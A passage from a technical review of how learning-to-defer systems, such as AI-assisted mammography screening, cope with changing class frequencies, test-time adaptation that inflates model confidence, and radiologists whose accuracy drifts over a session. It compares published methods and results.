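In all the tests so far, the priors change only once. If they keep changing, the system has to decide how much old data to use. It needs to average over many cases, because a single case provides very little information. With the classifier from the screening example, BBSE estimates a prior above 100% from one flagged image and a negative prior from one unflagged image.

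Suppose the share of women with cancer rises steadily from 10% to 30% over 10,000 cases. At the end, an average over the latest 100 cases lags the true share by 0.1 points but has a standard error of about 6 points. An average over the latest 1,000 lags by 1 point, with a standard error of about 2. An average over all 10,000 has a standard error of 0.6 points but is 10 points too low. The best window depends on how fast the share is changing, which is unknown.

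Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, compared three ways of updating the priors used for reweighting:

- Follow The History averages the estimates from all past cases and has no setting to tune.
- The fixed-window version averages the latest 100, 1,000 or 10,000.
- Online gradient descent moves the class weights a small step after each case, in the direction that lowers the estimated error. Its learning rate is √(2/T)/L, where T is the planned number of cases and L is the size of the largest gradient.

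The tests of these methods used 100,000 CIFAR-10 images. In one set, the mix alternated between 55% dogs and 55% cats, with every other class at 5%. The frozen classifier's error was about 11.6%. When the mix switched every 10,000 images, a window of 1,000 images reduced the error to 7.8%, while a window of 10,000 reduced it only to 10.8%. When the mix switched every 100 images, a window of 100 raised the error to 12.2%, because much of the window still came from the previous mix. Full history and gradient descent beat the frozen classifier in every test, but full history never did much better than the best single reweighting chosen in hindsight. Gradient descent sometimes did. For example, when the intervals between switches kept doubling, its error was 8.9%, compared with 10.3% for the best single reweighting.

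*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* updates the model's parameters instead of reweighting its output. After each batch, the algorithm weights the old labelled data by the estimated current priors and takes one gradient step on it. The best step size is proportional to (V/T)^(1/3), where T is now the number of batches and V is the total movement of the priors over the run. A rise in cancer from 10% to 30% adds 0.4 to V, because each class's prior changes by 0.2. V is unknown in advance, so the algorithm, ATLAS, runs several copies with different step sizes, each twice the previous one, and gives most weight to the copies with the lowest estimated loss. For 10,000 batches it needs nine copies. A variant called ATLAS-ADA also uses patterns in past priors, such as a regular cycle, to anticipate the next batch.

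If developers changed the model's parameters in a deferral system, they would also have to refit the deferral rule's estimate of when the model is right, because that estimate applies to the old model.

*Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) returns to reweighting a frozen model. Its method, FLH-FTL, keeps running averages that started at different times and gives more weight to those that have predicted recent estimates well. It therefore averages over a longer period when the priors are stable and a shorter one after they change, without a preset window.

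ATLAS and FLH-FTL both have a bound on dynamic regret, which is the system's extra loss compared with the best choice at each step rather than the best fixed choice. The bound is of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V is the total change in the class mix over T steps, and no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. If the class mix keeps switching at a constant rate, V grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. The bound then does not guarantee that the extra loss per case shrinks as the system runs longer.

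### How much of the loss the online methods recover

ATLAS-ADA's error was between a quarter and a half lower than the frozen model's on six datasets, in streams where the class mix switched abruptly and at random. Its error was 14.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 20.8% for the frozen model, and 6.9% on EuroSAT satellite images, compared with 14.1%. The ATLAS-ADA paper does not include a comparison with known priors.

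Baby and colleagues do include a classifier reweighted with the true current priors. If we treat its accuracy as the best achievable, we can use their average errors to calculate the share of loss recovered under the same kind of random switching, over 1,000 batches of ten cases. Many of the published errors are given as whole percentages, so some of the shares could be off by several percentage points.

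| Data | Error, frozen | Error, known priors | Best fixed reweighting in hindsight | Full history | FLH-FTL | ATLAS | Gradient descent on the class weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 8.6% | 3.7% | 45% | 43% | 65% | 12% | 14% |
| MNIST | 4.9% | 2.5% | 21% | 17% | 21% | −13% | −54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 5.4% | 38% | 47% | 57% | 28% | 0% |
| EuroSAT | 13% | 3.9% | 22% | 33% | 42% | 33% | −11% |
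| Clothing images | 15% | 3.7% | 63% | 58% | 65% | 27% | 44% |
| Preprint abstracts | 23% | 7.7% | 20% | 20% | 26% | 13% | 0% |

FLH-FTL recovered 21% to 65% of the loss and never did worse than the frozen model. But much of this gain didn't require tracking. A single reweighting chosen in hindsight recovered 20% to 63%, and FLH-FTL improved on that by less than ten points on three of the six datasets. When the priors moved in a smooth cycle, FLH-FTL recovered 25% to 70%, and the plain average over all past cases did almost as well.

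The negative shares on MNIST come from only three runs per method, and gradient descent varied widely between runs. ATLAS also looks much worse here than in its own paper, where it cut the error on MNIST from 1.8% to 1.0% in runs ten times as long. One likely reason is that Baby and colleagues held out less labelled data for the updates, and ATLAS trains on that data. In their tests, competing methods improved as the held-out set grew, while FLH-FTL stayed about the same. An operator with few spare labels therefore has a reason to prefer reweighting.

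In *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, Hu and Barria (2025) adapted EM to update after every case. A constant in the algorithm sets the size of the updates, so the operator again has to trade speed against precision. They tested the method on CIFAR-100 with models trained on unbalanced data. In one setting, the rarest class had about a tenth as many training images as the most common. There, the online method reduced the divergence between estimated and true priors to 0.108, from 0.190 for ordinary EM. Accuracy was 63.1%, against 63.4% for EM, so, as with LEIP, a better estimate did not produce better answers. The experiment shows that the method can learn from a stream, but because the priors stayed fixed within each run, it did not test whether the method can follow a changing prior.

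In the same experiments, BBSE can fail badly when some classes are rare in training. When the rarest class was about a fiftieth as frequent as the most common one, accuracy in one setting was 40.6% after BBSE and 50.3% after EM. The confusion matrix is hard to estimate with so few examples of a class. The comparison doesn't include a frozen model, but a loss of about ten points relative to EM is a serious concern for cancer screening, where the disease is rare.

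### Natural drift

Resampled test sets satisfy the label-shift assumption by construction, but real streams satisfy it only approximately. Wu and colleagues sorted abstracts of computer science preprints by date, trained a classifier for 23 subject categories on the older half, and tested it on the newest quarter (58,437 papers). The popularity of the subjects changed over the years, but the vocabulary within each subject presumably changed too, which reweighting can't correct.

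The frozen classifier had an error of 27.2%. Gradient descent reduced this to 25.5% and full history to 25.6%, about the same as the best fixed reweighting chosen with the true labels. A window of 100 papers raised the error to 30.1% because it holds only about four papers per category. Windows of 1,000 and 10,000 papers did better than the frozen classifier but worse than full history. The comparison did not include known moving priors, so the share of loss recovered again cannot be calculated.

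The improvement of 1.7 points is much smaller than in the simulations. On preprint abstracts with simulated random switching, ATLAS-ADA lowered the error by 10 points, although the categories and classifiers differed. The simulated shifts are probably much larger than most real ones, so the simulated gains are a poor guide to what an operator should expect. In another natural test, ATLAS and ATLAS-ADA had the lowest errors throughout a stream of phone sensor data used to recognise six ways of moving about.

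### From accuracy to deferral

The accuracy gain from a class-frequency correction can be larger or smaller when the model answers every case than when the system defers some. In the earlier screening example, where cancer rises from 10% to 30% of cases, the correction changes the model's answer from "healthy" to "cancer" for frozen scores between 20.6% and 50%. Accuracy measured on all cases includes all of these changes. However, the frozen deferral rule already sends cases with scores from 28.6% to 61.5% to the radiologist, so the system would not use the model's new answer for most of the range from 20.6% to 50%.

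Testing only the model's accuracy also misses some of the correction's benefit. After the change, the radiologist should read images with frozen scores from 9.4% to 29.3%. For those below 20.6%, the corrected model still predicts "healthy", so its accuracy does not change. The correction helps there only by sending the images to the radiologist, who is more likely to be right. To measure this benefit, an experiment needs the expert's answers on the same cases, along with a frozen rule and a rule that uses the true priors.

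## Controlled experiments: adapting the model on unlabelled inputs

Correcting class frequencies doesn't help when a new mammography machine changes how the images look. Test-time adaptation is meant to handle such changes by updating the deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives. Researchers have tested it mostly on photographs and judged it mostly by accuracy. A deferral rule also relies on the model's confidence, which adaptation can distort even when it improves accuracy.

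### The main methods

The simplest method re-estimates normalisation statistics. Many networks have layers that subtract a mean from each internal feature and divide by a standard deviation, both computed from the training data. The method recomputes them on the new images. If a new machine makes every image brighter, subtracting the new mean removes much of the difference.

Entropy minimisation also changes some of the network's parameters. Entropy is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 100% and highest when all classes are equally likely. Tent, a method from 2021, uses gradient descent to lower the entropy of the predictions on each batch. It updates only the normalisation layers (*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, 2026). Many variants have followed, and according to *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026), the vast majority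 of work in the field still minimises entropy.

With pseudo-labels, the model trains on its own predictions as if they were true labels, so a wrong prediction becomes a wrong training label. *Learning with Calibration* (2025) gives the example of SHOT, which freezes the final classifier and updates the part of the network that extracts features.

The most cautious approach is temperature scaling, which adjusts only one scalar. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence without changing the answers, but without labels, how far confidence should move is a guess.

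### Why minimising entropy endangers deferral

Suppose a model distinguishes cancer from healthy. Its raw score, or logit, is z, and its probability of cancer is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The derivative of H with respect to p is log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z. The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

dH/dz = −z × p(1 − p)

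Gradient descent moves the logit z against the gradient, so a positive z rises and a negative z falls. Every step makes the model more confident in the answer it already gives. The true label doesn't appear in the formula, so this happens whether the answer is right or wrong. Training on a pseudo-label moves z in the same direction.

Suppose the system defers images on which the model's confidence is below 80%. It defers an image with a 70% probability of cancer, which corresponds to a logit of 0.85. If adaptation raises the logit to 1.5, the probability becomes 82% and the model answers. The prediction is "cancer" both times, so a test of the model's accuracy would show no change, but the radiologist no longer sees the image. Adaptation pushes the logit hardest at a confidence of about 82%, close to where an operator might well set the threshold.

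The formula treats each logit as if it moved independently. In a real network, an update changes parameters shared by all images, and confidence can fall on some images. If logits did move independently in small steps, their order would stay the same, and a higher threshold would restore the old routing. Updating shared parameters can also change the order, in which case no threshold would restore the old routing.

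### What happens to confidence in experiments

The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts cases into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band. A band with 82% average confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 12 points.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, separated changes in confidence from changes in the answer. They adapted CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes, to ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The three middle columns cover only the images on which the frozen and adapted models gave the same answer. The frozen model's accuracy on the whole set was 47.8%.

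| Method | Images with the same answer | Rise in confidence | Rise in calibration error | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 83% | 12.9 points | 10.5 points | 52.0% |
| TPS | 66% | 29.7 points | 20.3 points | 58.3% |
| TDA | 90% | 8.8 points | 8.6 points | 49.0% |
| DPE | 61% | 29.5 points | 19.2 points | 58.1% |

The two methods that improved accuracy most also inflated confidence most. TPT and TPS minimise entropy, but TDA compares each image with stored earlier ones, so inflated confidence isn't confined to entropy minimisation. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) found that entropy minimisation lowered entropy on both correct and incorrect answers.

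Jiang and colleagues' remedy, ZAEC, runs the frozen model alongside the adapted one on every image. If the adapted prediction has lower entropy than the frozen one, ZAEC raises the temperature for that image until the entropies match. This reduced DPE's calibration error on ImageNet-A from 35.3% to 11.1% without changing any answers. With two classes, equal entropy means equal confidence, so the adapted model's confidence would never exceed the frozen model's. A deferral system with a fixed confidence threshold would therefore still defer every image that the frozen system deferred, even if adaptation had made the model much better at classifying them.

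This caution can worsen calibration when the frozen model is already underconfident, as it was on Caltech101, a set of everyday object photographs. DPE's extra confidence cut the calibration error there from 5.1% to 1.7%, but ZAEC raised it back up to 5.4%.

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 methods on similar models. On ten specialised image datasets, the most accurate method, ECALP, raised one CLIP model's average accuracy from 55.8% to 59.4%, but the adapted model's calibration error was 32.2%, compared with 5.7% for the frozen model. The paper also tested ranking by removing half of the classes from the model's list and checking whether the model was less confident on images from those classes. The frozen model ranked an image from a remaining class above one from a removed class 66.2% of the time. The adapted models did so between 62.1% and 65.6%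 of the time, depending on the method. These drops are small, but resetting a threshold can't reverse them. However, the test concerns unfamiliar classes, and a model could get worse at spotting those without getting worse at ranking its ordinary errors.

### Repairing confidence while the model adapts

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran Tent on photographs with one constant type of noise. Calibration error rose throughout the run and ended at three times its initial level. The type of noise stayed the same, so the updates must have caused the increase. In a separate test, they kept the model fixed and changed the type of corruption. Calibration fluctuated considerably there too, so freezing the model doesn't guarantee reliable confidence either.

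One proposed method measures confidence by style invariance. It makes 20 variants of each image by adding random noise to the mean and spread of its early features, which mostly reflect style, such as contrast. The initial confidence is the share of variants for which the model gives the same answer as for the original. The method then distorts the content of the image as well. If the answer still often stays the same, the model is probably ignoring the content, and the method lowers the confidence.

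The table shows average calibration error over 12 combinations of network and adaptation method. The steady streams have one type of corruption throughout, while in the changing streams corruptions come and go in stretches of varying length.

| How the system sets confidence | CIFAR-10-C, steady | CIFAR-10-C, changing | CIFAR-100-C, steady | CIFAR-100-C, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from old validation data | 21.9% | 18.3% | 13.8% | 44.4% |
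| Average over random dropout of units | 13.8% | 15.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |
| Temperature from blended test images | 13.9% | 15.4% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| Style invariance | 7.7% | 7.1% | 6.8% | 5.5% |

The first row most closely resembles a deferral system that keeps its old calibration while the model adapts, and its results are often very poor. Style invariance did best in all four columns. The comparison doesn't include a frozen model, so we can't tell whether adapting the model and then repairing its confidence beats leaving it alone.

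A very inaccurate model can also have low calibration error. On CIFAR-100-C with steady corruption, a larger network adapted by the EATA method classified only 19.4% of images correctly, while another method, SAR, reached 55.8%. With style invariance, EATA's calibration error was 5.6%, slightly lower than SAR's 6.6%. In a deferral system, well-calibrated confidence would at least send most of the failing model's cases to the expert, but that would leave the expert with almost the whole workload.

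### Adjusting one scalar without labels

In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) tested the most cautious approach on graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. The method, STAC, estimates the model's accuracy in two ways. One estimate is the share of cases whose confidence exceeds a cut-off from the old data. The other is how often the model gives the same answer after random changes to the features and links. STAC takes the lower estimate and picks the temperature at which average confidence matches it.

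On simulated graphs with noisier features, STAC reduced calibration error from 20.3% to 10.0%. The best temperature, chosen with the true labels, reached 2.4%, so STAC recovered 58% of the loss. On five real graphs with added noise, it made calibration worse every time:

| Graph | Unadjusted | Old temperature | STAC | Best temperature | Share STAC recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 14.5% | 20.6% | 20.0% | 2.2% | −45% |
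| Amazon-ratings | 8.5% | 7.5% | 43.2% | 2.4% | −569% |
| Tolokers | 13.2% | 5.2% | 16.8% | 1.5% | −31% |
| Minesweeper | 12.3% | 7.2% | 12.8% | 2.0% | −5% |
| Questions | 2.4% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 0.7% | −24% |

On Amazon-ratings, STAC estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true figure was 38%, and this gap accounts for nearly all of its calibration error. The scalar was adequate, since the best temperature worked well on every graph, but the method lacked a reliable estimate of accuracy. A hundred randomly chosen labelled cases would have given an estimate with a standard error of about 5 points, small enough to rule out 81%.

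A single temperature left the ranking of errors unchanged in Bahi's tests, as expected. Giving each item its own temperature changed the ranking only slightly, and information about the graph's structure didn't help.

### Small batches and changing class frequencies

An adapting model also has to estimate the change from a limited number of inputs. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, analyse a simple case that resembles re-estimating a normalisation mean. In screening terms, suppose each image has one score, which averages −2 for healthy women and +2 for women with cancer, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The model answers "cancer" when the score is above zero. If a new machine adds the same amount to every score, the system can correct for this by moving the cut-off to the average score of the latest batch.

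When the classes are equally common, the batch average is noisy partly because a batch can, by chance, contain more women with cancer than without. Recentring therefore makes fewer errors than the frozen cut-off only if the true shift is larger than about √(2² + 1²)/√n, where n is the batch size. This threshold is roughly 0.56 for 16 images and 0.14 for 256.

A change in class frequencies causes a different problem, which larger batches don't solve. If 80% of the women have cancer instead of 50%, the average score rises from 0 to 1.2, just as it would if a new machine added 1.2 to every score. With a very large batch, the error rates are:

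| Why the average rose to 1.2 | Frozen cut-off at 0 | Recentred cut-off at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| New machine adds 1.2 to every score | 10.6% | 2.3% |
| Cancer rises from 50% to 80% of cases | 2.3% | 17.0% |

In the second row, the best cut-off is about −0.35, because a given score is now more likely to mean cancer. Recentring moves the cut-off in the wrong direction. A class-frequency correction can adjust for more cancer when a new machine has caused the shift in scores, and recentring can make the opposite error. In this example, the full distribution of scores would distinguish the two causes. If the relation between inputs and labels may also have changed, even unlimited unlabelled data may not show whether adapting will help.

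### Correlated streams

Jhawar and Wang then used real images to compare a frozen model with four adaptation methods, including Tent and re-estimating normalisation statistics. The frozen model was the best choice in about half of the simulated deployments on CIFAR-100-C and 46% of those on DomainNet-126, a dataset with photographs, drawings and other styles.

One test presented the same images in random order and in correlated order. The best choice differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 pairs on CIFAR-100-C and 33 of 36 on DomainNet-126. An adapting model changes with each batch, so its answers can depend on the order of the images, while a frozen model's do not. With an adapting model, a hospital that reads routine screening images in the morning and images of women with symptoms in the afternoon could therefore get different results from one that mixes them.

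A selector that ignored the order of the images did no better on DomainNet-126 than always keeping the frozen model. A selector given 11 numbers describing how the frozen model's outputs varied between successive groups of 32 images found the best choice in 93% of deployments. But on CIFAR-100-C with randomly varied streams, information about order gave no advantage. These tests measured only accuracy, so the best choice for a deferral system could be different.

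### Long runs and collapse

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) benchmarked ten methods and found that results depend heavily on the settings, that a model can over-adapt as updates accumulate, and that the methods are weak under label shift. Most of the later studies above confirm that adaptation is unreliable, but add that a method can look successful when judged by accuracy and still make the model's confidence estimates worse.

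Prolonged entropy minimisation can make a model collapse into giving the same prediction for every input. If a screening model classifies every woman as healthy with complete certainty, its predictions have zero entropy, the lowest possible value. Its accuracy would also be very high, because cancer is rare in screening. An operator who monitored only entropy or overall accuracy could miss the failure, and a confidence-based rule would defer no cases.

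The survey describes several safeguards. SHOT, for instance, also maximises the entropy of the average prediction in each batch, which discourages the model from putting everything in one class. But with two classes this term favours equal numbers of each, a poor target where fewer than 2% of women have cancer. SAR, as Nam and colleagues used it, learns only from predictions with less than 40% of the maximum entropy, which for two classes means a confidence above about 92%. A deferral system would probably leave most of those cases to the model anyway, but learning from them still changes the model's confidence on the others.

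A safeguard or method that works on one model may fail on another. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, DPE improved the average accuracy of the ordinary CLIP model, but it reduced accuracy on pet breeds from 76% to 3% on a version of CLIP with different training. Restarting from the original model for every image prevents errors from building up, but it doesn't prevent overconfidence. TPT, which restarts in this way, doubled calibration error on the specialised datasets. Methods that carry information from one case to the next can also lose accuracy when someone mixes manipulated images into the stream.

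### An adapted model with an old deferral rule

When adaptation raises the model's confidence, a fixed confidence threshold defers fewer cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues' separate deferral rule relies on the old model's probabilities and pattern of errors. Adaptation changes both, and either change may make the rule wrong.

In Mozannar and Sontag's network, "defer" is an extra output beside the classes. Suppose the model is 70% sure of cancer and the radiologist is right 80% of the time. The ideal outputs are 0.39 for cancer, 0.17 for healthy and 0.44 for "defer", so the system defers. If entropy minimisation on the two classes raises their logit difference from 0.85 to 1.5 and leaves the "defer" logit unchanged, the cancer output grows to 0.54 before rescaling. This exceeds the 0.44 for "defer", so the model answers instead of deferring. Including "defer" in the entropy avoids this mistake,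 but adaptation then tends to reinforce whichever output is already largest. Adaptation may also change the "defer" output by altering the features it uses, even though the radiologist's accuracy has not changed.

After adapting the model, an operator can leave the deferral rule unchanged, refit it on reviewed cases, or keep using the old model for routing. Suppose the frozen model has 70% confidence on each of 1,000 images from a new machine and is right on 70% of them. The radiologist is right on 85%, and each consultation carries a penalty of 0.05, so the model should answer only where its accuracy is above 80%. Adaptation raises the model's accuracy to 90% on 600 images but lowers it to 60% on the other 400, for an average of 78%, and its confidence rises above 80% on all 1,000.

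| Choice | Total loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model and frozen rule | 200 | 0% |
| Adapted model, old rule | 220 | −33% |
| Adapted model, old model's confidence for routing | 200 | 0% |
| Adapted model, refitted rule, confidence doesn't separate the two groups | 200 | 0% |
| Adapted model, refitted rule, confidence separates the two groups | 140 | 100% |

Under the old deferral rule, adapting the model raises its accuracy by 8 points but makes the system worse. The model now answers all 1,000 images and makes 220 errors. Previously, the radiologist made 150 errors and the consultation fees were equivalent to another 50, for a total loss of 200. Refitting the rule helps only if the adapted model is more confident on the 600 images it reads well than on the other 400.

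Routing by the old model's confidence prevents the artificial rise in coverage but requires running two models. That confidence also describes only the old model's answers. In Jiang and colleagues' ImageNet-A test, the two models disagreed on 10% to 39% of images, depending on the method. If the adapted model collapses, the old model's confidence may still be 95% when the system gives a wrong answer. Deferring whenever the two models disagree would be a sensible precaution, though it could overload the radiologist if disagreements are common.

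Refitting requires labels for images whose confidence has just risen above the threshold, so the operator has to send a random sample of the cases the model handles itself for review. With a sample of 100, the 78% accuracy in the example would have a standard error of about 4 points, which is too large to establish that accuracy is below 80%. The labels remain usable as the model changes, because the operator can run each new version on the stored images.

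Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, do something similar with old labelled data. For each version of the adapted model, they choose the uncertainty threshold that best separates errors from correct answers on those data. They use this threshold to monitor risk, not to decide which cases to defer. The approach needs no new labels, but a model adapted to a new machine may behave differently on images from the old machine.

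Schirmer and colleagues note that separating errors from correct answers requires only a good ranking, a much weaker condition than calibration. Deferral often needs more, because the rule compares the model's confidence with the expert's accuracy. Suppose the model has 90% confidence on image A and 72% on image B, and the radiologist's chances of being right are 95% and 80%. The radiologist's advantage is 5 points on A and 8 on B, so B should have higher priority for deferral. If adaptation doubles both logits, the model's confidence rises to 99% on A and 87% on B. The model is still less certain about B, but the rule now gives A higher priority. A change that preserves the ranking by confidence can therefore spoil the ranking for deferral whenever the expert's accuracy varies between cases.

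### The missing test of a complete system

No published experiment seems to combine test-time adaptation with a complete learning-to-defer system. Mou and colleagues come closest, with tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech, but the change they study is in the experts' accuracy.

The calibration results support the prediction that if confidence rises faster than accuracy and the threshold stays the same, the model will tend to answer more cases that it should defer. They can't show how many, because the average rise in confidence doesn't determine which images cross the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, an image that goes from 30% to 60% is still deferred, while a rise of only 3 points is enough for the model to answer an image that was at 78%. The harm also depends on how good the expert is on the images that cross the threshold. Noise that confuses the model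 may make the radiologist's task harder too, in which case it could be right for the model to keep more images.

Nor does a repair that lowers calibration error necessarily improve routing, since it may leave the ranking of cases as it was.

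## Controlled experiments: experts whose accuracy changes

A deferral rule can also go wrong when the expert gets better or worse, even if the inputs and the model stay the same. Experiments on this problem are recent and mostly use simulated experts, since few datasets record one person's answers in order over a long session.

### How much people's accuracy changes

Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a 1997 study in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms read without a break. Another study that Mou and colleagues use compared 117,402 preliminary reports by radiology residents with the final versions after review. Similarity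 between the two versions fell as the day went on. It rose again around midday, but less so towards the end of the week. Similarity is only a rough guide to accuracy, because a reviewer may also change the wording.

Large changes within a session may be uncommon in easier work. For CIFAR-10H, 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 small photographs. Mou and colleagues found only 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second half, and nine of these had failed the dataset's attention checks.

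A change in an expert's accuracy affects routing only if it changes whether the expert or the model is more likely to be right, so time-aware routing can help only where their accuracies cross. If a radiologist's accuracy on some kind of image falls from 97% to 92% and the model's is 85%, the system should keep deferring those images to the radiologist (ignoring fees).

### A deferral output with a memory

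Mou and colleagues' system, EDA-L2D (expert-drift-adapted learning to defer), keeps Mozannar and Sontag's loss and their extra "defer" output, but lets that output vary over a session. One version has a separate "defer" output for each position in the session, so the 30th case has its own. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next. For each case, this network combines three things:

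- the features of the current image
- its memory of the session so far
- whether the expert was right the last time the system found out

If the model answered the previous case, the third item keeps its old value. During training, the network receives feedback after every case on whether the expert was correct. After deployment, it receives this feedback only if the case was deferred and somebody checks the expert's answer in time. The network's weights stay fixed after deployment, so the system adapts only through its memory.

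The first experiment used sequences of 50 CIFAR-10 photographs. The simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three CIFAR-10H annotators, chosen because their accuracy drifted markedly. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about the first 120 of the 200 images and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004 dropped to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120 and then recovered. Annotator 54 improved early, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. The baseline was an ordinary deferral rule trained on the same data without information about time.

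| System accuracy | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-blind rule | 90.38% | 91.51% | 93.93% |
| Separate output for each position | 93.83% | 93.52% | 94.86% |
| Recurrent, with feedback | 93.70% | 93.66% | 94.84% |
| Recurrent, without feedback | 93.34% | 93.62% | 94.80% |

The recurrent rule gained 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points over the time-blind rule. Removing all feedback reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, so between 89% and 98% of the gain came from patterns the network had learned before deployment. The network can in effect count cases, and it learned in training that annotator 1004 has a lapse halfway through. The largest reduction, 0.36 points for annotator 454, is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.21.

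For annotator 454, feedback that arrived only every ten cases added 0.15 points instead of 0.36. Feedback with 30% of the outcomes reversed still added 0.27, and feedback on only a quarter of the deferred cases added 0.25. Delayed feedback was therefore a bigger problem than wrong or missing feedback, which makes sense when the expert keeps changing.

At any given position, the simulated expert is equally accurate on every image, so moving the threshold would be enough to keep up with the drift. The comparison doesn't include a frozen rule whose threshold follows the expert's recent accuracy, which would be a natural competitor. The annotator with the largest gain, 454, had also passed only six of ten attention checks, below the dataset's limit of 75%. An employer with similar checks might simply have stopped using this person.

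### Replaying the real answers

Real answers differ from the simulation because people find some images harder than others, so Mou and colleagues also replayed each annotator's 200 actual answers in order. The table shows the gain over the time-blind rule in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with feedback | 3.8 (1.7 to 6.0) | 1.8 (0.5 to 3.3) | 0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) |
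| Recurrent, without feedback | 3.5 (1.3 to 5.7) | 2.0 (0.7 to 3.5) | 0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) |

The gains are close to the simulated ones, and clearly above zero for two of the three annotators. Again, feedback made almost no difference.

This is good evidence that the simulation's uniform accuracy did not create the gains. It is weaker evidence about deployment, because the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers that the test replays. The rule for annotator 1004 had therefore learned the timing of a lapse, which is information no real system could have had in advance. Training on one session and replaying another by the same person would be a stronger test, but each annotator's record is a single sequence of 200 images.

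### When the expert departs from the pattern

Feedback should matter more when the expert does something that the training data didn't contain. To test this, Mou and colleagues lowered the simulated expert's accuracy by up to 15 points for five cases, at various positions, without retraining the rule. These are the results during the largest drop, in percentage points:

| | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
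|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the time-blind rule, no extra drop | 3.33 | 2.15 | 0.90 |
| Gain during the unexpected drop | 2.43 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Part of the second figure due to feedback | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

For annotator 1004, feedback accounts for about half of the gain that remained during the drop. Without feedback, the rule for annotator 54 would have done slightly worse than the time-blind rule. Feedback therefore helped as intended, but the unexpected drop removed much more of the gain than feedback restored.

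A second test extended the sessions from 50 cases to 60. In the extra cases, the expert's accuracy stayed at the final value of the trained curve or was up to 10 points higher or lower. The recurrent rule stayed 5.7 to 8.2 points ahead of the time-blind rule with annotator 454, but it was 1.6 points behind with annotator 54 after a 10-point fall and 0.5 points behind with annotator 1004 after a 10-point rise. The simpler version, with separate outputs, reused its last output and stayed ahead of the time-blind rule throughout, so it was safer in sessions longer than any in the training data.

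### Chest X-rays with amplified drift

The medical experiment used CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings. Mou and colleagues took the shape of the drift from the study of residents' reports and scaled it to run from 69.5% to 88.5% accuracy, the range they found among individual radiologists and findings. They judged this drift too small to change the deferral decision over the week, so they amplified it until the simulated expert's accuracy ran from about 50% to 100%. They describe the result as a stress test.

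The area under the curve, averaged over the findings, rose from 0.792 with the time-blind rule to 0.836 with the recurrent one, and from 0.774 to 0.806 when the drift pattern came from an emergency department. The version with separate outputs reached 0.837 and 0.807 without receiving feedback, so these gains don't depend on feedback either. When a single model covered the whole week in the emergency department, the recurrent version did worse than the one with separate outputs (0.795 against 0.804).

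This experiment shows that a time-aware rule can track an expert whose accuracy drifts strongly. The drift had to be amplified, which suggests that ordinary daily variation among radiologists may be too small for such a rule to help much, at least with this model and these findings.

In the third experiment, the system classified 24,783 tweets as hate speech, merely offensive or neither. The tweets came in blocks of ten, and the simulated expert's accuracy declined steadily, rose and then fell, or improved with practice. In each case, it crossed the classifier's accuracy of about 88% at least once. The recurrent rule scored 0.9 to 1.4 points higher than the time-blind rule and 0.1 to 0.5 points higher than separate models for each position. The experiment had no run without feedback, so it is unclear whether feedback explains the gain over the separate models.

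### When deferring causes the fatigue

In EDA-L2D's experiments, the expert's accuracy follows the same curve no matter how many cases the system defers. In FALCON, Zhang and colleagues' fatigue-aware system, the simulated expert's accuracy depends on a workload count that increases by one with each deferral. Accuracy first rises as the expert warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve.

This changes the ideal rule, because deferring a case now lowers the expert's accuracy on later ones. Suppose two images remain, and a radiologist has a 90% chance of being right on the next image she reads and an 80% chance on the one after. The model has an 85% chance of being right on the first image and a 60% chance on the second. A system that compares accuracies case by case would defer both images, for an expected 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70 right answers. Leaving the first image to the model and deferring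 only the second raises the expected number to 0.85 + 0.90 = 1.75.

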